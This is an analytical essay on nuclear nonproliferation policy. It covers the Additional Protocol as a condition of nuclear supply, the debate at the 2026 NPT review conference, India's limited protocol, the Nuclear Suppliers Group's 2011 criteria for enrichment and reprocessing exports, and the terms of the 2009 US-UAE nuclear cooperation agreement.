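Congress came close to requiring the Additional Protocol in Section 1264 of the defence authorisation act for the 2020 fiscal year. Under that section, the President cannot submit the proliferation assessment for a partner without the Protocol until 90 days after sending a report to the foreign affairs and armed services committees of both chambers. The report must describe how the agreement would advance American security and defence interests and would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons.

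Congress does not have to approve the report, and after the 90 days the agreement can go through the normal review. The law is therefore more lenient about a missing protocol than about any of the nine requirements in Section 123, since an agreement that fails one of those needs a favourable vote in Congress. The Trump administration sent Congress such a report for Saudi Arabia in November 2025.

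Section 1264 does not apply to governments that already had a 123 agreement in effect on 19 June 2019. Kerr and Nikitin list 25 active partners, counting the European Atomic Energy Community as one, and all but Argentina and Brazil have an Additional Protocol in force. Argentina's 123 agreement was signed in February 1996, before the model Protocol existed, and expires in October 2027. Brazil's expires in September 2029. The parties can agree to extend either one, and the President would apparently not have to send a report first, because both were in effect on the 2019 date.

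The high proportion of partners with a protocol is weak evidence of American leverage. Australia, for instance, had been an American nuclear partner since 1956 and was one of the Protocol's leading advocates when it adopted it. The United Arab Emirates is a better example of leverage, because its agreement barred American nuclear exports until its protocol was in force.

### Is a condition of sale still voluntary?

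Opponents argue that supply conditions make a voluntary measure compulsory. A country that cannot build its own reactors has to import them, so if every supplier requires an Additional Protocol, that country can refuse to sign only by giving up nuclear power.

Several governments raised this objection at the 2026 NPT review conference, according to an automatic transcript of the 4 May session (United Nations, *(Main Committee II) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty*, 2026). Indonesia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, called on states not to restrict nuclear exports to countries with comprehensive safeguards. Libya, speaking for the Arab Group, complained of export conditions that went beyond the treaty. Egypt described efforts to make the Protocol mandatory as a clear violation of the treaty.

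These governments accept some supply conditions. In 1995 the NPT's members agreed that new supply arrangements should require comprehensive safeguards, and the Non-Aligned states reaffirmed that decision in 2024, according to a United Nations meeting record. They object to conditions that suppliers add on their own. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties' *Safeguards* (2025) expresses concern at "unilaterally imposed prescriptions". These states also point out that they have already renounced nuclear weapons, while five NPT members keep theirs. At the 2026 conference, Egypt, on behalf of the Arab Group, asked for wording from 2010 under which protocols should apply universally once all nuclear weapons are gone.

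Supporters of the Protocol reply that it serves an obligation already in the NPT. A 2025 United Nations working paper, available from Japan's foreign ministry, argues that the IAEA can fully achieve the aims of Article III only if a state has both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. Russia's delegate disputed this at the conference, saying that comprehensive agreements did not originally provide for checks on undeclared activities and that the NPT does not require such checks.

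The supporters have the stronger argument here. A state that hides nuclear material already breaches its comprehensive agreement, as South Korea did, but that does not mean every state must accept the Protocol's tools for finding hidden material. A state can decline to sign the Protocol, though a supplier can then refuse to sell to it.

On 18 May delegates argued over whether the final document should call the Protocol "voluntary". The United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), another automatic transcript, records Brazil, Argentina, Egypt (for the Arab Group) and Russia asking for text stressing that joining is a voluntary and sovereign decision. Japan, France and Australia wanted to delete "voluntary", which France and Australia considered redundant beside "sovereign". Cameroon objected to describing the two agreements together as an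 "enhanced verification standard", because this might imply that the Protocol was a condition for nuclear cooperation.

The conference ended without an agreed document after a dispute over Iran blocked the last attempts at consensus (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026).

The dispute is not simply between sellers and buyers. Argentina, Brazil and Russia all belong to the NSG. Costa Rica, which has no nuclear power plants, urged suppliers to make the highest safeguards standards a condition of export support.

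The objection is stronger against a common rule than against Australia's. A buyer that doesn't want to sign the protocol can avoid one supplier's condition by buying from another. If all the suppliers adopted the same condition, it would be much more effective, but signing would be hard to describe as a free choice.

### India's protocol

In September 2008 the NSG exempted India from its 1992 rule. Suppliers may now export to Indian sites that are under IAEA safeguards, even though India also runs a military programme that is not inspected. As part of the arrangement, India committed to signing an Additional Protocol for its civil nuclear facilities.

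India described the elements it would accept in a letter to the IAEA dated 8 September, two days after the suppliers had granted the exemption. The IAEA's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the Government of India* (2009) contains the resulting draft:

| Measure in the model Protocol | India's protocol |
|---|---|
| Reports on exports of listed equipment and impure uranium or thorium | Included |
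| Rules on inspectors' appointments, visas and communications | Included |
| Declarations of fuel-cycle research, equipment manufacture, mines and future plans | Omitted |
| Maps and descriptions of buildings on nuclear sites | Omitted |
| Confirmation of equipment imports | Omitted |
| Complementary access, including environmental sampling | Omitted |

The export reports help the IAEA check the declarations of the countries that India sells to. India must clarify its reports on request, but only where this is relevant to safeguards in a state that has accepted comprehensive ones. The Protocol also must not interfere with nuclear activities that India conducts outside its safeguards agreement "for its own purposes", a provision included at India's request.

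India's protocol gives inspectors no right to complementary access, which could have helped them check for undeclared work at India's civil sites. There is still a reasonable case for a shorter protocol. The full version helps inspectors look for a secret weapons programme, and India is already known to have nuclear weapons. The IAEA's board had also told its director general to negotiate protocols with states outside the comprehensive safeguards system based on whatever measures those states would accept.

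A supplier that checks only whether a state has a protocol will miss this difference. Kerr and Nikitin's table lists India's protocol as in force, as it does Japan's and Canada's. In October 2012 Australia exempted India from its rule against selling uranium to states outside the NPT, according to DFAT's *Appendix B*. Australia's published policy mentions no similar exemption from the Protocol requirement, so India's thinner protocol evidently satisfies it. In July 2026 the two governments signed the administrative arrangement that makes long-term uranium exports to India possible, according to Power Line's *India and Australia finalise arrangements for Australian uranium exports to India* (2026).

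## What must a state show before it can import enrichment or reprocessing technology?

A state that wants to buy enrichment or reprocessing technology from a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group should meet six criteria, which concern its treaty record, its export controls and its promises to the supplier. It should also have an Additional Protocol in force or, for the time being, a substitute that the IAEA's board has approved. The group agreed on these conditions in June 2011. Suppliers may still refuse to sell to a state that meets all of them.

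### From "restraint" to criteria

The earlier rules, from 1978, were much shorter. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (2003) reproduces a late version. Under paragraph 6, suppliers should "exercise restraint" in transferring sensitive plants and technology, and should encourage buyers to accept supplier or multinational participation instead of building a purely national plant. Under paragraph 7, the buyer should agree not to enrich uranium beyond 20% in the supplied plant, or any other plant based on the same technology, without the supplier's consent.

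Suppliers mostly practised restraint, although nobody had defined it. McGoldrick (2011), a former American negotiator, recalls in *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology* that in the mid-1970s a few exporters were negotiating sales to South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan, Iran and Brazil, none of which had a commercial reason to want the technology. Under American pressure, France stopped authorising new sales of reprocessing plants in December 1976, and West Germany did the same in June 1977.

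According to *The Revised Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines* (Viski, 2012), the United States first suggested stricter rules in 2001. Russia had just sold India 57 tons of reactor fuel under an exception meant for safety emergencies, and American officials worried that a supplier might similarly stretch the rules to export something more dangerous. In a February 2004 speech, President Bush asked suppliers to refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have a full-scale, working plant.

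Nearly every other member rejected this, because it would have divided states permanently into those with the technology and those without. France proposed criteria that any state could try to meet. The United States held out for four years, then accepted the French approach in the spring of 2008 but asked for three additions. Suppliers should sell only "black boxes", meaning plants that the buyer can run but not copy. They should consider whether a sale would make the buyer's neighbours want the same technology. And they should not sell to states that had promised to do without it, a condition aimed at the two Koreas, which had made that promise in a 1992 declaration.

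By November 2008 the negotiators had a draft with no disputed passages left in brackets, which became known as the "clean text". They took another two and a half years to agree.

| Government | Objection | What the members did |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | A black-box rule would stop it from buying centrifuges and improving them to compete in the enrichment market | Limited the rule to technologies proven by the end of 2008 |
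| South Korea | Its 1992 promise would disqualify it | Dropped the criterion |
| Argentina and Brazil | Neither had an Additional Protocol | Allowed other safeguards "pending" a protocol |
| Turkey | Suppliers might decide that it was in an unstable region | Deleted the references to stability and to a credible need for the technology |
| South Africa | The Protocol is voluntary, so suppliers should not require it | Moved the Protocol out of the list of criteria and reworded the exception |

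Several of the objectors, including the Netherlands, had strong non-proliferation records. The Netherlands argued that suppliers should deny the technology only to states that had misbehaved. Spain and Switzerland objected for commercial reasons, because they wanted full access to centrifuge designs if they ever joined Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company.

South Africa changed its argument during the negotiations. Pretorius (2013), in *Nuclear Politics of Denial*, explains that Brazil and Argentina's refusal had spared it from objecting alone until the 2008 draft exempted them. In 2011 its chief representative, Abdul Minty, told Pretorius that South Africa objected to the exemption, not to the Protocol itself. South Africa considered it hypocritical to require a protocol of everyone else while excusing two of the group's own members. It was the last to consent, at the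 group's June 2011 meeting in Noordwijk, the Netherlands.

### The six criteria

The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011) contains the text that the members adopted. Under paragraph 6(a), suppliers should not authorise a transfer unless the buyer meets "at least" these criteria:

1. It belongs to the NPT and fully complies with it. This rules out India, Israel and Pakistan, and India's 2008 exemption makes no difference here.
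2. It has no open safeguards problem. The IAEA's board must not be considering a report of a serious breach or still be asking the state for extra steps to restore confidence, and the IAEA must be able to carry out its inspections there. The bar lifts if the board or the UN Security Council decides that there are adequate assurances.
3. It follows the group's guidelines itself and has reported to the Security Council that it has effective export controls.
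4. It has an agreement with the supplier's government that excludes explosive uses, provides for permanent safeguards and covers transfers to third countries.
5. It has promised the supplier to guard the plant and material to an agreed standard.
6. It has committed itself to the IAEA's safety standards and adheres to the accepted safety conventions.

The negotiators narrowed the second criterion after 2008. The draft disqualified a state if the IAEA's staff had identified a breach in any report to the board, including the annual report. Under the final text, a breach disqualifies a state only while the board is still considering the report that identified it. South Korea's undeclared experiments would therefore not count against it, because the board finished discussing them in 2004.

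The third criterion should make it harder for a buyer to pass the technology on the way A. Q. Khan's network did. But it relies partly on the buyer's own report, and the supplier does not have to check how well the buyer's customs service works. The last three criteria are mostly commitments that a willing buyer can make while negotiating the sale.

The six criteria are a serious obstacle for a state in trouble with the IAEA, but McGoldrick notes that most states pursuing nuclear energy would meet them. None of them concerns whether the buyer needs the plant. A country with one or two reactors could meet all six, even though it can buy fuel more cheaply than it can make it and its interest in enrichment is therefore a reason for suspicion.

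### What the supplier may still consider

The 2008 draft did address need. It called on every supplier to consider whether the buyer had a "credible and coherent rationale" for the technology and how the sale would affect stability. After Turkey objected, the members replaced these passages with a general one in paragraph 6(b). Under that paragraph, suppliers should consult the buyer to make sure that the purpose is peaceful, and may consider any relevant factors "at their national discretion".

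The change from the draft to the final text matters when a supplier is eager to sell. The draft would have required the supplier to consider the buyer's needs and neighbours, but the final text lets it decide that neither is relevant. *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (Hibbs 2011) concludes that the change has no effect in substance, since a supplier can still refuse a sale for the reasons Turkey disliked, but that is true only of a cautious supplier.

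Two smaller provisions limit this freedom somewhat. Suppliers should show extra restraint if more than one member has recently refused to sell dual-use goods (goods with both nuclear and other uses) to organisations in the buyer's country. Under paragraph 6(d), a supplier should also consult the other members about the non-proliferation terms before the transfer begins, which gives them a chance to object.

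### The Argentine-Brazilian exception

Under paragraph 6(c), suppliers should authorise a transfer only if the buyer has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force "or, pending this", is implementing appropriate safeguards agreements with the IAEA. These agreements can include a regional system to account for nuclear material, if the IAEA's board has approved it.

The members had one regional system in mind, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Until the 1990s, other governments suspected Brazil and Argentina of having nuclear weapons programmes. In 1991 the two countries agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up ABACC to keep common accounts of their nuclear material and organise mutual inspections. Later that year they signed the Quadripartite Agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, under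 which the two agencies inspect jointly. The only other regional system belongs to the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which has an Additional Protocol anyway.

Through ABACC, Argentina and Brazil, neighbours and former rivals, regularly inspect each other's declared nuclear material. But ABACC does not give inspectors the Additional Protocol's rights to look for undeclared material. The Quadripartite Agreement is an ordinary comprehensive safeguards agreement, so the IAEA cannot draw its broader conclusion for either country and can visit undeclared places only through a special inspection, which is rarely used.

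*The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*, by Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, defends the exception. It accepts that ABACC and the Protocol are not equivalent, but argues that each provides more confidence than a comprehensive agreement alone. It adds that Argentina and Brazil already had enrichment and reprocessing technology, and that no problems had arisen under their joint system. Goorevich chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Consultative Group, so the account is well informed but hardly disinterested.

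Their argument is stronger for the supplied plant than for what the buyer might learn from it. ABACC's inspectors would visit an imported enrichment plant and could notice misuse. But if engineers copied the machines and installed them in an undeclared building, only the Protocol would give the IAEA a good chance of finding them. Before the vote, the Carnegie Endowment (2011) published a similar criticism, that a regional system could meet the group's stated objective only if it gave the IAEA the same access as the Protocol.

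Governments disagree about what "pending this" means. Within days of the decision, ABACC's *Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) recognizes the Quadripartite Agreement as an alternative criterion* (2011) quoted Brazil's foreign ministry as saying that Brazil had a recognised alternative to the Protocol. According to Pretorius, the United States held that the group would keep reviewing whether the two countries had joined the Protocol. Hibbs found that officials from many supplier states shared Brazil's reading, although he doubted that anyone would sell the technology to either country. The text sets no deadline, and fifteen years later neither country has signed a protocol, so in practice Brazil's reading has prevailed.

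An earlier draft would have accepted only regional systems that existed before a certain year, but the members removed that cutoff, so the exception remains open to other countries. Pretorius suggests that South Africa and Egypt could in theory create their own system, which would help Egypt because it refuses to accept a protocol until other governments address Israel's nuclear weapons. The IAEA's board would still have to approve the system. When Jonas and colleagues wrote, no government had proposed one.

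### Extra conditions for enrichment

Paragraph 7 applies only to enrichment. Reprocessing has no equivalent rules, and a black-box rule would make less sense for reprocessing because governments declassified the technology long ago.

The first condition is a 20% ceiling on uranium enrichment. The supplier should seek a legally binding promise that neither the plant nor any other plant based on its technology will enrich above that level, and should design the plant so that it can't, as far as practicable. The new text drops the provision that let a buyer exceed 20% with the supplier's consent. The ceiling keeps a buyer from lawfully making weapon-grade uranium, but a buyer that stockpiled uranium at 20% would have little enrichment work left to reach weapon grade.

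The second condition is black-box transfer. Suppliers should avoid handing over "enabling design and manufacturing technology" and should seek the buyer's agreement to terms that do not let it replicate the plant. Typically, the supplier makes the centrifuges in its own factory and delivers them finished. The buyer learns how to operate the plant and receives what its regulators need to judge its safety, but does not learn how to make the fast-spinning rotors. The rule is meant to prevent cases like Pakistan's, whose programme began with centrifuge designs stolen from Dutch and German enrichment programmes.

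A black box protects the design but does not stop the buyer from misusing the plant, so inspections and the 20% ceiling remain necessary. The box is not completely secure either. McGoldrick points out that a government could seize the plant, take a centrifuge apart and use what it learned to improve its own machines. How much this would help depends on the technology and the skill of the country's engineers.

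Under Canada's compromise with the United States, the black-box rule covers enrichment technologies demonstrated "on a significant scale" by 31 December 2008. Companies from different countries can develop newer technologies together and share them freely, but the rule takes effect before they deploy a prototype. Partners in an existing joint enterprise, such as Urenco, may also go on sharing among themselves the designs that the rule withholds from customers.

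The text does not define "a significant scale", which matters for laser enrichment. The 2008 draft listed the technologies it covered, including lasers. The final text has no such list, so a laser process that had worked only in a laboratory by 2008 probably counts as new. Silex, an Australian laser process, is also hard to put in a black box because the lasers need a lot of attention from the plant's operators.

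Under the remaining provisions, the supplier and buyer should consult the IAEA before construction starts, so that they can design the plant for easy inspection. The supplier should also confirm that the buyer's security is at least as good as its own. From 2013, the members are to review the enrichment rules every five years to take account of new technology and commercial practice.

These reviews seem to have changed little. The IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) repeats both paragraphs with different cross-references and a few small edits. On its website, the Nuclear Suppliers Group describes the changes its members agreed in 2023 as updates to the lists of controlled goods. Slides from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) still list sensitive exports under paragraph 6 and enrichment under paragraph 7.

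### What suppliers have transferred

McGoldrick lists the main civil transfers that members had made or agreed by early 2011:

| Technology | Recipient | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Urenco centrifuges | Urenco's plant in the United States | Black box |
| Urenco centrifuges | The French company Areva, for a plant in France | No access to classified designs |
| Russian centrifuges | China | Black box |
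| Silex laser process | General Electric, in the United States | Transfer of the technology itself |
| French and American reprocessing technology | Japan | Shared because Japan already had such technology |

All the recipients were in countries that already had enrichment or reprocessing technology. Viski (2012) likewise found no case since the group's formation in which a state had first acquired either capability by openly importing it. The United States, which also had long experience of enrichment, later brought into force an agreement with France, Britain, the Netherlands and Germany on building centrifuge plants on American soil, according to the UK government's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (2012).

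This record is weak evidence of how the 2011 criteria would work. Most of the guidelines apply only to exports to states without nuclear weapons, and Japan is the only such state in the table. The United States, France and China already had nuclear weapons when they received centrifuges, so the black box mainly protected the seller's commercial and technical secrets. These sales show that a supplier can build a working plant abroad without handing over its designs, but not whether a black box would stop a government that wanted to copy the machines for a weapons programme.

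### Fixed criteria or case-by-case judgement?

Fixed criteria let buyers know what they must do to qualify, and make it embarrassing for a supplier to sell to a state that has plainly failed to meet them. McGoldrick adds that they favour NPT members over states outside the treaty, which partly answers the complaint that restrictions violate Article IV.

The criteria can also help a supplier that is eager to sell. Under the old rule, the supplier had to explain why a sale was consistent with restraint. Now it can point out that the buyer meets every criterion, as McGoldrick warned before the vote that suppliers might do. The opening of paragraph 7 strengthens the supplier's case by declaring all states that meet the criteria eligible for enrichment technology and adding that the special conditions may not take away their rights.

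In 1995 the United States learned that Russia's atomic energy minister had secretly agreed to supply Iran with a centrifuge plant. Iran belonged to the NPT, had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and faced no IAEA finding of a breach, so it would have met the first two of today's criteria. Paragraph 6(c) would have blocked the sale because Iran had no Additional Protocol, but the model text for such protocols did not exist until 1997. American pressure on Moscow, based on a judgement about Iran's intentions, stopped the sale. Russia promised to limit its nuclear cooperation to the Bushehr reactor project, but Russian organisations kept helping Iranian research centres with sensitive technology.

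The seller had judged the deal acceptable, so judgement worked here only because another government found out and had the influence to intervene. The best argument for the 2011 text is that it combines criteria with judgement. The criteria set a minimum, and each supplier can still refuse a buyer that meets it. The combination is weakest when a supplier wants the sale and the buyer has a clean record, because other governments can then object only through the consultation under paragraph 6(d), and they have no veto.

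### Who enforces the rules?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no procedure for settling disagreements about its guidelines or punishing a member that ignores them. Russia claimed an exception to the guidelines when it sold India fuel in 2001. Most members thought the sale broke the rules, but they could only protest, and Russia used the same exception for another sale to India in 2006.

Some countries have stronger reasons than others to follow the guidelines. Viski argues that European Union members must apply them, because EU law requires their export decisions to conform to the commitments they have made in such groups. American law goes further, according to McGoldrick, by providing for cuts in economic and military aid to countries that supply or receive enrichment or reprocessing technology, and for an end to nuclear cooperation with countries that agree to such transfers. These penalties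 are a serious threat to a government that depends on American aid or reactor fuel, but much less so to Russia or China.

Commercial interest has probably done as much as the guidelines to limit open sales. In 2011 only the United States, Russia, Urenco and the French-led company Eurodif sold enrichment services internationally, and none of them had much reason to create a competitor. States that acquired the technology for weapons mostly avoided applying for export licences. Viski lists the methods they used instead, including buying dual-use goods, forging the certificates that name a product's final user, recruiting foreign scientists and dealing with smuggling networks.

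## What did the United Arab Emirates give up in 2009, and what did it get?

In 2009 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised the United States that it would have no enrichment or reprocessing on its territory, whoever supplied the technology. In return it got access to American nuclear technology, a qualified promise of help with fuel and permission to send used fuel to Europe. South Korean companies then built four reactors there. The UAE gave up little at the time, because it had no enrichment or reprocessing industry to close and had already announced that it did not want one.

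### From policy to obligation

Emirati officials expected their country to need 40 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2020, up from 16, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*. They thought that natural gas would run short, that burning oil at home would reduce export income, and that solar and wind could meet only 6% to 7% of peak demand. Nuclear power looked attractive, but a new programme across the Gulf from Iran would worry other governments, so the UAE tried to reassure them in advance. In a policy paper dated March 2008 and released on 20 April, it renounced domestic enrichment and reprocessing in favour of long-term contracts for foreign fuel.

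The next day the UAE repeated the pledge in a memorandum of understanding with the United States, which was not legally binding. Bahrain and Saudi Arabia made similar preliminary pledges that year. Negotiators then wrote three versions of a 123 agreement, each stricter than the one before:

| Text | Consequence if the UAE started enriching |
|---|---|
| Memorandum, April 2008 | No legal consequence |
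| Draft agreement, November 2008 | No specific one, since the United States could end cooperation only after a nuclear explosion |
| Agreement signed in January 2009 | The United States could terminate the agreement at 90 days' notice |
| Agreement signed in May 2009 | The UAE would be in breach, and the United States could end cooperation, demand its goods back and terminate the agreement |

Two senior members of Congress, Representative Howard Berman and Senator Richard Lugar, argued that the November draft would not stop the UAE from enriching uranium. Wasson (2009) reports in *White House Signs Nuclear Cooperation Agreement With UAE* that the negotiators added the termination right to meet these objections. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice signed the revised agreement on 15 January 2009, five days before President Bush left office, but Bush did not send it to Congress.

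The January text mentioned the renunciation only in the preamble, and critics argued that a pledge there might not be binding, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., UAE Sign New Nuclear Cooperation Pact*. If the UAE had built an enrichment plant, the United States could have used its right to terminate the agreement, but the UAE could have replied that it had broken no binding promise.

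The Obama administration and the UAE reopened the text, mainly to add an explicit prohibition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009) contains the final version, signed on 21 May, with the administration's explanations. President Obama wrote to Congress that the new Article 7 would make Emirati policy legally binding. No American partner had accepted such an obligation in a 123 agreement before.

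Other objections in Congress concerned the UAE's export controls. A. Q. Khan's smuggling network had used the UAE as a hub, and American officials said that companies there were helping Iran to buy parts for its weapons programmes. Representative Ileana Ros-Lehtinen introduced a bill to block the agreement until the President certified that the UAE had stopped such shipments. The UAE had adopted a stronger export control law in 2007, but by mid-2010 it had still not issued the regulations to implement the law. Representative Brad Sherman complained that the administration had missed a chance to use the agreement as leverage.

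Congress let the review period end on 17 October without blocking the agreement, which entered into force on 17 December 2009. Ros-Lehtinen herself had by then co-sponsored a resolution to approve it. Congress had helped secure a ban on plants that the UAE did not plan to build, but it had not helped secure a comparable condition on the trade with Iran, which was the more immediate problem.

The phrase "gold standard" came later. State Department spokesman P. J. Crowley used it for the Emirati agreement at a press briefing in August 2010. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) applies it to the permanent renunciation of enrichment and reprocessing, and notes that members of Congress often mean the Additional Protocol as well. The UAE Embassy's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation* page also uses the phrase.

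### What Article 7 forbids

Under Article 7, the UAE "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory". The agreement defines these as plants mainly for enriching uranium, reprocessing nuclear fuel, making fuel that contains plutonium, or producing heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium.

The article also bars activities "for, or relating to" enrichment or reprocessing, which should cover laboratory research, whereas the two Koreas' 1992 promise mentioned only facilities. The UAE may not change the form of plutonium, highly enriched uranium or used fuel, except by putting it in a reactor or, if the United States agrees, examining it afterwards.

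Article 6 contains the usual American consent rights, which are tied to supplied goods. Article 7 has no such limit, so it would apply even to a centrifuge that Emirati engineers designed and ran on Emirati uranium.

The UAE would breach Article 7 if a French company built an enrichment plant in Abu Dhabi, even though France promised the United States nothing in this agreement. Critics in 2009 had objected that the restriction did not bind other suppliers, such as France. Emirati officials said that their agreement with France did not cover enrichment technology either, and that its preamble described the UAE's renunciation.

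The ban leaves some activities open. Because it applies only within the UAE's territory, the government could buy a share in an enrichment company abroad. It may also mine uranium and make ordinary fuel from imported low-enriched uranium. The two governments can amend the ban whenever they both agree. Under the Agreed Minute, an annex with the same legal force as the agreement, any enrichment or reprocessing of supplied material that the two governments approve must take place outside the UAE.

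The UAE wrote the same prohibition into its nuclear law in October 2009. It could repeal that law on its own, but Article 7 would still bind it.

### Inspections before exports

Before the United States licensed any nuclear export under the agreement, the Agreed Minute required the UAE to bring its Additional Protocol into force and to end its small quantities protocol, which suspended most ordinary safeguards. The UAE still had the original version of that protocol, so without this condition it could have kept the exemption until it held more than a kilogram of plutonium or enriched uranium.

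The UAE signed its Additional Protocol in April 2009 and brought it into force on 20 December 2010, a year after the 123 agreement. No earlier American agreement had made the Protocol a precondition for exports. Requiring the Protocol first gave the United States leverage, because withholding a first shipment is much easier than recovering goods from a partner that has broken its commitments.

If the IAEA stops applying safeguards for any reason, Article 10(4) requires the two governments to immediately arrange a replacement that gives equivalent assurance. Under the Agreed Minute, the United States could then review the design of plants, require records and send inspectors to account for supplied material. The UAE may object to particular inspectors, but not unreasonably. Another government could share the work if the UAE approved.

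These fallback rights cover American goods and the material made with them. They include no right to search the rest of the country for centrifuges, so American inspectors could monitor the supplied fuel but would have trouble checking compliance with Article 7.

### What happens after a breach, or after 30 years

If the UAE materially violates Article 7, Article 13 lets the United States stop cooperating, require the return of what it supplied and any plutonium made with it, and terminate the agreement on 90 days' notice. The same applies to serious breaches of the rules on storage, transfers, security, military use and safeguards. The UAE has matching rights if the United States commits a breach.

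The agreement protects the party at fault in two ways. A government that takes its goods back must pay fair market value for them. It must also consider whether the breach was deliberate and, if it was not, try to allow a reasonable time to correct it. The second protection could help the UAE after an accounting error or a security lapse, but the UAE could hardly claim to have built an enrichment plant by accident.

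The right of return is also weaker than it sounds. The United States could take back fresh fuel or spare parts, but no one will dismantle a working reactor and ship its radioactive components overseas. Cutting off fuel, parts and services would be a more realistic threat.

Even without a breach, the United States may also, in exceptional circumstances, require the UAE to send plutonium or enriched uranium covered by the agreement to America or a third country. This includes the plutonium in used fuel. American negotiators took the provision from their 1981 agreement with Egypt.

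The agreement runs for 30 years, until December 2039, but the enrichment ban in Article 7 can last longer. Under Article 17, it continues for as long as material, equipment or components covered by the agreement remain in the UAE or under its control, unless both governments agree that these items no longer matter for safeguards. The UAE therefore can't wait for the agreement to expire and then start enriching uranium while American parts are still in its reactors. It could in principle end the ban by removing every covered item, but this is hardly practical while it depends on those items for electricity.

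Article 12 provides that nothing in the agreement affects the parties' "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy under the NPT. The more sensible reading is that the UAE keeps this right but has promised the United States not to use part of it at home, because Article 7 would be pointless if Article 12 allowed the UAE to enrich uranium anyway. Elsewhere the agreement calls the renunciation a "voluntary decision". The UAE could thus make the promise without conceding that the NPT itself excludes enrichment, a concession that many other states would have resented.

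### The promise of equal terms

A state that accepts strict conditions risks seeing a neighbour get easier ones. The Agreed Minute addresses this with a US assurance that the UAE's terms "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect than" those in US civil nuclear agreements with other Middle Eastern states that have no nuclear weapons. If one of those states gets better terms, the UAE can ask for the details and then require the United States to consult it "regarding the possibility of amending this Agreement" to restore equality.

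The equal-terms clause, which news reports usually describe as a right to renegotiate, only requires the United States to talk. Article 14 allows amendments only if both governments agree, and an amendment would also need a new proliferation assessment and another review by Congress. If the United States refused, the UAE could reasonably complain of a broken assurance. But violating the clause is not grounds for termination under Article 13, and Article 7 would stay in force during the dispute. Under the agreement, disputes go to negotiation or another peaceful method that both sides accept, so the UAE could not take the matter to a court or an arbitrator on its own.

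The clause came from the 1981 Egyptian agreement, which promised Egypt equally favourable terms and safeguards no more restrictive than those required of any other state in the region. According to the Congressional Research Service, that promise meant the United States had to make the Emirati agreement at least as strict as Egypt's. The United States made it stricter, and gave the UAE the same protection against easier terms for other states in the region.

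The clause gives the United States a reason not to offer a neighbour easier terms, since the UAE might then ask for them too, but the United States may still offer them. The Congressional Research Service therefore overstates the clause's effect when it describes the Emirati conditions as minimum standards for later American agreements in the Middle East.

### Fuel, reactors and a way out for the waste

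A country that gives up enrichment depends on foreign governments to keep its reactors running. Article 4(5) requires the United States to try, as far as is "necessary and feasible", to keep the UAE reliably supplied with fuel, including through timely exports, but it does not guarantee delivery. The agreement also limits how much nuclear material the UAE may receive, but the two governments must take the renunciation into account when they set the limit. That should help the UAE justify a larger reserve. In 2008 the UAE had also pledged $10 million towards an international fuel bank, which the IAEA's board approved in December 2010.

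Giving up reprocessing made used fuel harder to deal with. At the UAE's request, the United States agreed in advance to let the UAE send used fuel to France or Britain for storage or reprocessing, if those countries' rules allow it. Few partners had received such consent before. Any plutonium that a European plant separates can return to the UAE only with further American agreement. The fuel must also stay within the European Atomic Energy Community, which Britain has since left, so only France still meets the agreement's terms as written.

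The United States also promised not to withhold its consent for commercial advantage. This was a sensible request by the UAE, because the United States held a veto and American companies were competing for Emirati contracts.

After bidding closed in late 2009, the UAE gave the largest contract to South Korea's Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), which would build four APR1400 reactors at Barakah, near the Saudi border. South Korea's export bank agreed to lend $10 billion. The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026) explains that the UAE still needed the American agreement, because the APR1400 contains a good deal of American technology and the American company Westinghouse was a key contractor. This gave the United States influence over a project that its own companies did not lead.

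The UAE had planned to finish all four reactors at Barakah by 2020, but the last began commercial operation in September 2024. Each has a capacity of about 1,400 megawatts, and together they can generate around 40 terawatt-hours a year, about a quarter of the country's electricity. According to The National, Barakah's output was particularly useful in 2026, when Iran attacked gas installations. Iran also launched a drone towards the plant that May, but it caused no serious damage.

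Barakah's size gives some idea of what the UAE gave up. Based on Carlson's figures for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, an enrichment plant big enough to fuel Barakah could instead make about 150 significant quantities of weapon-grade uranium a year. The four reactors also discharge used fuel containing roughly 1,100 kg of plutonium a year, or about 140 significant quantities.

The UAE probably did not need Article 7 to get these reactors. American law did not require it, and President Bush had approved an earlier text without it, though it did make the agreement easier to defend in Congress. The UAE gave up no existing capability by accepting it, since the State Department assessed that the country had "virtually no indigenous science and technology base" in the nuclear field. The case is therefore good evidence that a willing state can turn its own policy into a lasting obligation, but much weaker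 evidence that a supplier can get the same promise from a state that wants to enrich uranium.

### Who checks the pledge?

The agreement sets up no inspectorate for Article 7. The UAE made this promise to the United States alone, so the American government has to decide whether the UAE is keeping it. The IAEA would have no breach of the NPT to report if the UAE declared an enrichment plant and put it under safeguards.

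The IAEA still produces most of the evidence the United States would need. The UAE's declarations under the Additional Protocol should reveal any work towards enrichment, and inspectors can look for undeclared work. The United States does not automatically see these declarations, but the Agreed Minute obliges the UAE, on request, to authorise the IAEA to share information about how it applies safeguards to activities under the agreement. American officials can also draw on information from their intelligence agencies and from companies working in the country.

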